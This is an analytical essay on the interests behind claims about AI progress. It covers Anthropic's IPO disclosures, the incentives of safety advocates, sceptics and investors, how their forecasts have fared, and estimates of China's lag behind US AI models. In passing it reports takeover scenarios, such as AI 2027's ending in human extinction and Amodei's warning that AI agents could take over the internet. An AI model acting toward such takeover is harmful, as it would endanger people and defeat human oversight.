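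The most direct reward for a high estimate is a higher share price. Anthropic planned to raise up to $64.4 billion from the public at $70 to $78 a share, plus $26 billion from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic заявила о планах привлечь до $90 млрд на IPO*. If the $64.4 billion assumes the highest price, the same shares would raise about $57.8 billion at the lowest, a difference of $6.6 billion. Some investors changed their valuation by much more than this, cutting it from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an event in October.

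Anthropic also needs investors to expect rapid growth because it has already committed to paying for that growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and contractual obligations of $895.4 billion. At the third-quarter rate, those obligations equal about 13 years of revenue.

A reputation for fast progress can help a developer recruit, since many researchers want to work on the most advanced systems. But an alarming estimate can drive people away. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives."

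High estimates may also lead to rules that burden smaller competitors more. Suppose a government, alarmed by rapid progress, required safety audits that cost each developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. The large company could benefit overall even though it disliked paying for the audits.

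Low estimates of AI progress help a developer avoid the obligations attached to its own safety thresholds. They also make new laws seem less urgent and give rivals fewer hints about how to go faster. A developer can also avoid those obligations by rewriting its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this pledge was similar to the pause Anthropic now advocates for the whole industry.

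A developer gains most if investors and others believe that its models will soon be extremely capable and that it has them under control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while concern about AI safety was so strong, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). In the prospectus that listed the dangers, Anthropic also predicted that AI would change the economy more than "industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet" had.

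### How securities law changes the incentives

The legal risk of a claim depends on where a company makes it. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Investors who sue over a blog post under the main anti-fraud rule must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Congress has protected many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits since 1995, but it excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public.

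Shareholders usually sue after the share price has fallen. A company therefore risks a lawsuit if it exaggerates its technology or fails to mention a danger that later materialises, but it risks very little by warning of a danger that never does. The lawyers who draft the list of risks do best, under the earlier formula, to give a worst-case estimate, because an omission is far riskier than a false alarm.

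Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as well as "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This practice may not fully explain the length of Anthropic's list, though. Its risks fill 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, while those of SpaceX, which also develops AI and went public in June, took up 38 of more than 250, or at most 15%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some of the difference may come from Anthropic's unusual ownership structure, which carries its own risks.

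A general warning in a prospectus is weak evidence. Suppose a careful lawyer would include a warning about self-improving AI 95% of the time if it were close and 90% of the time if it were not. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that it was close should move only to 51% after reading the warning. A company's admission that it has already overlooked large accelerations is stronger evidence, because a company would rarely volunteer this without cause. If a company would make that admission 60% of the time if self-improving AI were close and 15% of the time if it were not, the same observer should move from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but the contrast between a routine warning and a specific admission doesn't depend on them.

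Companies have a legal reason to make such admissions, because describing a problem as only a possibility when it has already occurred can mislead investors. In 2021, a US appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue a claim of this kind against Alphabet, which, after Google had discovered a privacy failure, continued to describe such failures as something that could happen. Anthropic's lawyers would have had the same concern about a prospectus that said research "may" outrun safety work if the company already knew it had missed past accelerations.

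Liability also gives some weight to Anthropic's statement that no existing model has met the threshold, since investors could sue if the company did not believe it. But courts are more lenient about judgements than about plain facts, and deciding whether a model has met the threshold takes a lot of judgement. The SEC did not verify the claim either, and the prospectus cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy.

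US law also restricts offers of shares before a company has publicly filed its registration statement, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Anthropic's announcement of 1 June was therefore brief and gave no price or number of shares. An essay about the future of AI does not mention shares, so it is hard to tell whether it is part of a public debate or an indirect advertisement.

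### The charge that warnings are marketing

David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who served as President Trump's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wants rules that hold back its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Anthropic rejects the accusation. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that both companies' talk of slowing down came across as "pre-IPO marketing", intended to address a public backlash.

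If Sacks is right, Anthropic exaggerates the danger because it wants regulation. Marcus's accusation is that the companies talk about restraint to calm a public that is already worried, which they could do without wanting regulation. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, took a view closer to Marcus's when he told Stokel-Walker that he did not think the June essay was "a genuine call to slow down".

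The timing in June gives the critics some support. Anthropic published its essay three days after submitting its draft prospectus, and Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within two weeks both companies issued warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. But these companies release models every four to six weeks and raise money constantly, so almost anything they publish will come close to a release or fundraising.

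The warnings began before the 2026 share sale, so they were not invented for it. OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority that could limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not developing AI safely. The companies may still have had commercial motives, since both were also raising money in 2023. Safety also became part of Anthropic's appeal to business customers, so warnings that at first hurt its business or did nothing for it may later have become profitable.

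Anthropic's defenders can also point to the political trouble its positions have caused it. The company has quarrelled with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models, and its warnings have drawn criticism from people close to the president. A company interested only in profit might have avoided these conflicts. But the Pentagon dispute is about how models are used. It shows that Anthropic will accept political trouble for some of its principles, but it is little evidence of whether the company overstates the speed of research.

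A third reply is that if warnings were meant to sell shares, they should be most prominent in the prospectus. But in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical matter, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) instead calls the prospectus "unparalleled in its willingness to discuss existential risk". Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic went further in discussing the risk than other companies do in a prospectus, but less far than it does in its essays.

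The muted tone is evidence against the idea that fear attracts investors, but it is consistent with Sacks's charge. A company seeking favourable rules would aim its warnings at legislators and voters, and might well use softer language with shareholders. Legal caution would produce the same difference in tone.

When Axios asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his motives in May, he said the aim had always been to "Tell the whole story", including risks and benefits (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The journalists saw the announcement as an attempt to strengthen Anthropic's image as responsible, but did not think this made the company's claims about self-improvement less real.

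Some employees have given stronger warnings than their employers. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon left before his equity vested, according to NDTV, so his warning probably cost him money. His departure is good evidence that he meant what he said but much weaker evidence that he was right, because the forensic experts and debaters in the earlier experiments apparently believed what they reported and were still mistaken.

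### How to tell conviction from strategy

Companies' private estimates would be the most useful evidence. If Anthropic's board papers and computing plans assumed slower progress than its essays, the charge that the essays are marketing would be much stronger. The little that is known about its August risk report suggests otherwise, since the confidential central estimate matched the public wording. The $895.4 billion in obligations suggests that Anthropic expects demand for its products to grow rapidly, but that growth need not depend on how fast its research is accelerating.

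The timing of developers' statements is a second source of evidence. Researchers could collect a developer's statements about research speed, code them without knowing their dates, and then check whether the estimates rise before share sales and fall before regulatory decisions. Stock analysts' forecasts follow a similar pattern. One share sale is too few to establish anything, but Anthropic will soon have to address shareholders every quarter, and OpenAI may follow.

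The details of the rules a company supports are also evidence of its motives. A developer that wants to hold back smaller competitors should prefer duties that apply to everyone. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, spares most start-ups by putting its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's endorsement therefore counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, though such a law could still burden a mid-sized rival more than Anthropic.

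Whether an AI company slows down does not settle whether it is sincere. In his September essay, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. A cynical company would make this choice, but so would a sincere one that believed slowing down on its own would only give the lead to someone less careful. The two would behave differently if Anthropic had a clear lead, because its policy would then require it to delay development in some circumstances, and it could not cite its competitors as a reason to continue.

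When a warning includes a forecast, observers can eventually check whether it was accurate, whatever the motive behind it. Amodei said in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. But if no such attack has happened by September 2027, he could still argue that AI had the ability and nobody used it. Anthropic's forecast that it may soon meet its own threshold is easier to check, as long as the company doesn't change the definition first.

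## Safety advocates, sceptics and investors, and how their forecasts have fared

Most people hear about AI progress from others who interpret prospectuses and risk reports for them, including campaigners who think AI is dangerous, critics who think it is overrated and investors who own part of the industry. These interpreters have interests too, and some have published forecasts that anyone can now compare with events.

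### Safety advocates

Safety advocates rely on donors who already worry about AI. The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity. It received $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, a page on an unofficial wiki. Most of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and 86% of its 2025 grants went to AI safety. A charity that decided AI progress was slow and harmless would have trouble raising money from such donors.

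Social standing can influence observers as well as income. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196*, published on thezvi in November, that people now trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. Mother Jones describes the non-profits concerned about existential risk as a small world. Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has said there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. In a group that small, someone who doubts that danger is near may be disagreeing with friends, employers and funders at once. But METR has acknowledged that some of its staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which could make an evaluator gentler with a developer.

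Many advocates also believe that a missed warning would be far worse than a false one. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that the AI Futures Project now expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027, and called for an industry-wide pause. They opened by saying that they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Publishing quickly makes sense if a month's delay could be disastrous. They gave median dates rather than worst-case estimates, so the fear of being late seems to have affected how much they checked their work more than which figures they chose.

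False alarms damage advocates' credibility. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, pushed back his dates in the winter of 2025–26. Antena 3 then ran a Romanian report, based on a Guardian article, under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The report mentioned that Gary Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction. Kokotajlo replied that his team's estimates were already later than 2027 when they published it. 2027 was the most likely single year, not the median, but few readers will have remembered that distinction. An advocate who expects such coverage has a reason to forecast cautiously.

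Money does not explain Kokotajlo's own position well. Industriemagazin's *AI 2027* reported that he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, a refusal he said could have cost him about $2 million in shares. But some advocates share investors' interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Jonas Vollmer, a member of the scenario's team, worked at a venture fund that had invested early in Anthropic. Fast progress would raise the value of that investment, and the pause his colleagues want would probably lower it.

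### Sceptics

Sceptics have an incentive to keep their audience. In the December 2026 newsletter article *Hyster-AI*, the journalist Higgins (2026) dismissed fear of recursive self-improvement as an unfounded panic. Readers must give an email address to finish the article. People who distrust the AI industry will subscribe to hear that its claims are empty, and some will pay for books and speeches with the same message. Safety advocates who write newsletters have the same incentive to please readers who fear AI, so it is a poor reason to believe one side over the other.

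Some sceptics have a professional stake in a different kind of AI. Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and now runs a start-up developing an alternative. Marcus has long favoured combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. If language models learned to do AI research unaided, both men would lose an argument they have made publicly for most of their careers, and LeCun's backers could lose money.

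Other sceptics have policy aims that compete with safety advocates' for attention. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of future superintelligence distracts from harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Legislatures have limited time, so widely reported high estimates of AI progress work against people who want that time spent on present harms. Sceptics can still support regulation. Marcus doubts the industry's claims and has campaigned for strict rules on it.

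Sceptics also risk less by being wrong, because a claim that something won't happen soon seldom includes a date. An advocate who predicts it for 2027 can lose credibility in 2028 if it hasn't happened.

### Investors

Investors in an AI developer gain if others believe its technology is improving quickly, and lose if governments or the company itself slow it down. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, dismissed employees' fears that AI could kill everyone as nonsense, according to Digi24, a Romanian outlet that relayed a Business Insider article. The same article reports that OpenAI's finance chief said the company's largest models can now train smaller ones, which Wall Street took to mean lower costs and some AI researchers found terrifying.

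Gerstner's comment was about the danger of AI, not the speed of its progress. An investor does best if people think progress is fast and safe, and he can give a high estimate of speed and a low estimate of danger without contradicting himself. His dismissal is weak evidence that the fears are unfounded, because a backer of both companies would probably have dismissed the fears even if they were justified.

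Investors lose their own money if they misjudge progress, which ought to make them careful about what they buy and sell, but their public statements need not match what they privately think. The risk of loss is also a weaker check on anyone who plans to sell soon after a company lists its shares, because optimism about the company then has to last only until they sell.

### How advocates' forecasts turned out

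If these interests drove forecasts, advocates would usually overestimate the pace of progress and sceptics would underestimate it.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is the best record of how an alarming forecast has fared. It compares 15 numerical predictions with what happened and estimates that, overall, events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. Its annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at around $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

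The overall figure depends on the grading method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating, and got between 0.58 and 0.66. The median of the individual predictions was 0.84. For METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, the ratio was 1.04 against a central run of the team's 2025 model but 0.66 against the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. Supporters and critics could each cite a figure that suits them. The team graded their own record, but they chose a headline figure that made their scenario look worse, which is some reassurance.

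So in 2025 the scenario was wrong in the direction that an advocate's interests would suggest. The revisions that followed are harder to explain this way, because AI Futures Project's mission did not change that winter, while its forecasts moved later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI in the meantime. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

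A larger group shows less sign of alarmism. At the start of 2025 a non-profit called AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress by the end of that year, and 421 responded. They were mostly early-career and unusually worried. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

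| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
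| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people expected catastrophe but underestimated four of the five test scores, two of them only slightly. They also underestimated revenue by almost half. The group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which OpenAI did. They overestimated public concern about AI, partly because some expected worries about safety to spread, as one would expect of people who find the subject important themselves.

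Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast faster progress than the rest, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

People with less of a stake in the debate have also underestimated AI. Epoch AI compares the biological-risk result with an earlier study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) drastically underestimated how much AI could help. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

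### Forecasts of the research speed-up

Advocates' forecasts of the research speed-up were also too low, if METR's estimate of a factor of about 2 is right. Todd, who co-founded a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, wrote in May 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, "but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration". Greenblatt's forecast for the year was 1.15 to 1.3. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either. In a METR (2026) survey on how much AI had raised the value of what people produced, the median answer was a factor of 2 for March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff seem to have been cautious about their own work, as their answers were fairly low.

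The AI Futures Project was surprised too. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues used that figure to derive a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a developer's entire research staff moved from about 2030 to 2027, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* on thezvi.

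By this measure, *AI 2027* went from too fast to too slow within a year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The two figures measure different things, because 1.7 is the speed-up in overall progress. By the reasoning in Cotra's example, a speed-up that large would require algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast.

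An older forecast with larger consequences came from Cotra, who in 2020 worked for a foundation that gave heavily to AI safety. She built an influential model of when AI would transform the economy, which assumed that algorithms became about 30% more efficient each year. A retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the true figure at about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of an image-recognition task that researchers had already made much easier, and had rounded down. She had also said she was least sure of this part of the model. The lower rate made her forecast less alarming, so the error doesn't look like an advocate's attempt to frighten people.

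### How sceptics' and investors' forecasts turned out

Prominent sceptics have made fewer forecasts that can be checked. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about what happens to the object. His prediction as stated was too pessimistic, though he can reply that a correct answer does not show an understanding of physics.

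LeCun's professional stake might explain his error, but Bryan Caplan, an economist with no AI research programme to defend, made a similar one. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had scored a D on one of his exams, he bet that no AI would earn As on five out of six of them by early 2029. Two months later GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam.

Neither example concerns the research speed-up. Sceptics reacted to METR's November report mainly by questioning its evidence, and one told readers that it was "missing too much", Mother Jones reported. No later event can prove that criticism wrong, though it may be fair. Marcus has made a more testable forecast by betting Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI will not manage eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

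Investors grade themselves more often. The State of AI Report, which the venture investor Nathan Benaich publishes each year, has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Toews (2025) graded the venture firm Radical Ventures' forecasts in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. His first prediction, that Meta would start charging for its Llama models, was wrong. Such totals don't show whether investors tend to overestimate the pace of AI progress, because they include forecasts about other things, such as Meta's prices. Testing for that would mean taking only the forecasts about pace and counting how many misses were too fast and how many were too slow.

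Leopold Aschenbrenner belongs to two of these groups. He warned in a 2024 essay that human-level AI could arrive by 2027, then founded an investment fund that would profit from rapid progress. A two-year scorecard of the essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fall behind. The deadline for his central forecast has not yet passed.

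### Why the record is a weak test

As with forensic experts and stock analysts, selection could make people's forecasts match their interests without changing anyone's mind. Someone who expects powerful AI soon is more likely to take a job in AI safety or buy shares in a developer, and someone who thinks language models are a dead end will build a career on something else. Anthropic's recruiting, as Business Insider describes it, also selects for people who were already worried. Because university researchers may be unmoved by an offer to get rich, the company tells them that AI is dangerous and that people like them are needed to make it safe.

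The 421 respondents also selected themselves. AI Digest found them mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X, which people who consider AI unimportant are unlikely to follow. The results therefore apply to a community that pays close attention to AI rather than to the average specialist.

One way to avoid this problem is to follow one person whose interests change. Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of rapid progress in 2021, a year before OpenAI hired him, so neither his salary there nor his later campaigning can have caused it. In February 2024, while he worked at OpenAI, his median date for human-level AI was 2027. It was still 2027 in January 2025, after he had left and become one of the company's best-known critics. This counts against the idea that his employer or his donors determined the date. But he is only one person, and OpenAI limited what he could say in public while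 he worked there.

Forecasting records are also weak evidence about motives, because few forecasts have come due and those that have are not independent. If AI improved unexpectedly fast in 2026, every forecaster would look too cautious at once, and ten low forecasts would be little more evidence about motives than one. Several forecasts that offer clearer tests come due in 2027. For example, Redwood Research notes that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

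The outcome is also in doubt. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would account for a speed-up of about 1.3, and Greenblatt would have been right. OpenAI later found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar measure. METR, which produced the main estimate used to judge advocates' forecasts, also belongs to their small community, although its staff had expected a lower number.

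Forecasters who predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly did not show that they could also predict how much AI would speed up research. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, which METR designed to track AI research, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, unlike the work inside an AI developer. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. Even under that assumption, the median estimate was only 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

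### Which errors match the interests

The simple incentive account fits some of these errors. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, worried forecasters expected the public to share their worries, and LeCun predicted a limit that language models soon passed. The account does not explain why Greenblatt, Todd, METR's staff and the AI Futures Project made forecasts of the research speed-up that were too low, or why Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was too low.

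Some of these advocates may have aimed low to protect their credibility. But if high forecasts are attributed to a wish to alarm and low ones to a fear of false alarms, the explanation can fit any result. To test it, a researcher would have to predict in advance which motive will dominate for which person, for example that advocates will become more cautious after a public embarrassment. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project did move its forecast dates later, but it attributed the change to a better model, and most of the mocking coverage came afterwards.

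Distrust of other people's motives may have contributed more to the low forecasts. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted a low Cybench score because they thought developers would be reluctant to publish good hacking results that might attract scrutiny, but developers did publish them. Safety advocates likewise hesitated to believe Anthropic when it reported that heavy users of one of its models felt twice as productive. *wunan's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a writer who suspected that the figures were inflated, but who added that, at face value, they would mean progress had been faster than even the most aggressive scenarios predicted.

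Mowshowitz thinks such people should have changed their minds months earlier. He argues on thezvi that developers had been warning about what they saw internally, and that the warnings should have been believable without METR's visit. This is easier to say in hindsight. The programmers' errors in METR's 2025 trial were a sound reason to discount what Anthropic's staff reported, though not to ignore it. Mowshowitz also worries that some forecasters are now overcorrecting. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, whereas Lifland and his colleagues all consider it likely.

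## What governments, security agencies and rivals say about AI progress

Governments also make claims about AI progress, and they too have interests. An American official who wants development to continue at full speed benefits if people think China is close behind, because a pause then looks reckless. The same official benefits if people worry less about the dangers of American AI, since they then see less need for a pause.

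### Why US officials say the country cannot pause

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported. He also said that day that there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* in The Straits Times.

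Bessent seems to have been addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. In late August, President Trump had warned that this opposition could give China an advantage. A frightening account of Chinese progress was therefore useful to the administration domestically, whether or not it was accurate.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent said the two governments also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release. So US officials do not deny that AI is dangerous, but they consider slowing down more dangerous.

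Whether the United States can pause depends partly on the size of its lead. If it is six months ahead and China's progress is independent, a three-month pause would still leave it three months ahead. But Bessent told a House committee in September that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", and that AI depends on advanced chips in which America has a substantial lead, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. If Chinese developers rely that heavily on American models, an American pause would slow them too, though they would still make some progress through their own research. The United States could then lose less than three months of its lead.

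During the Cold War, the armed services stood to gain money from their estimates of Soviet weapons. None of these statements about China shows a similar link between an agency's estimate and its budget. The clearest request for a public programme came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. The commission was not asking for money for itself. Bessent was mainly defending data centres that private companies pay for.

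### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government's main source of AI measurements is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and its duties include helping advance American leadership in AI. When it published its first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Lutnick wanted credit for the size of the lead that Bessent, a year later, wanted people to fear losing.

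CAISI (2026) estimated on 1 May that DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted these values to the test results and converted ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI found that the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

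DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was 3 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition, but 34 points behind on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software into another programming language. DeepSeek's technical report did not include PortBench or two other tests on which V4 Pro did poorly, which has the same effect as selective disclosure.

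To guard against selecting tests in its own favour, CAISI committed to them before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, a finding that must have been unwelcome to its political superiors. But tests chosen in advance can still favour one side. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, including mathematics, and would have found a smaller gap if it had given mathematics more weight.

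In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese company Z.ai's June model with earlier American ones. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, which put it about six months behind. On cyber tasks it was about four months behind, matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Z.ai claimed that its model ranked between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had strong reasons to impress investors. It had sold shares in Hong Kong in January and planned another listing in Shanghai, and its market value of $65 billion was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue.

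Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the estimate is a reasonable guide to China's position, but it excludes any stronger model that a Chinese company kept closed.

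Other estimates fall in a similar range. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports estimates of six to seven months from Epoch AI and three to six from Mozilla, which promotes open-source software. Ahmed also suggests the gap could grow to nine months. When Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July, Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind and probably six (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*).

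| Who made the estimate | Date | What they compared | Lag | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months | Customers and prestige |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro, on nine tests in five fields | About 8 months | A wide lead pleases the department it belongs to |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and on cyber tasks | About 6 and 4 months | The same |
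| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4–7 months | A narrow gap makes its work on open models more urgent |
| thezvi | July 2026 | Kimi K3, by personal judgement | At least 4, probably 6 months | A wide gap makes caution easier to defend |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Best models, on dozens of tests | 6.5 months | The same |
| Epoch AI, as Ahmed reported | November 2026 | General capability | 6–7 months | No obvious stake in either answer |

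The outside estimates range from three to eight months, although the people who made them want different policies. They agree far more closely than the US armed services did about Soviet missiles in August 1960. One likely reason is that Chinese developers publish their models, so CAISI and others can run them on their own machines without needing permission.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, instead puts the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how quickly scores rise on the underlying tests. Near the top of an easy test, a 3% difference could represent a large difference in ability. A narrow gap suggests that American export controls have failed, though it could lead Washington to tighten them.

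How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the test. It ranked first at building web pages when people compared the results, but solved only about 39% of the problems on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath, where some American models solved close to 90% (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also describes a large gap on cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

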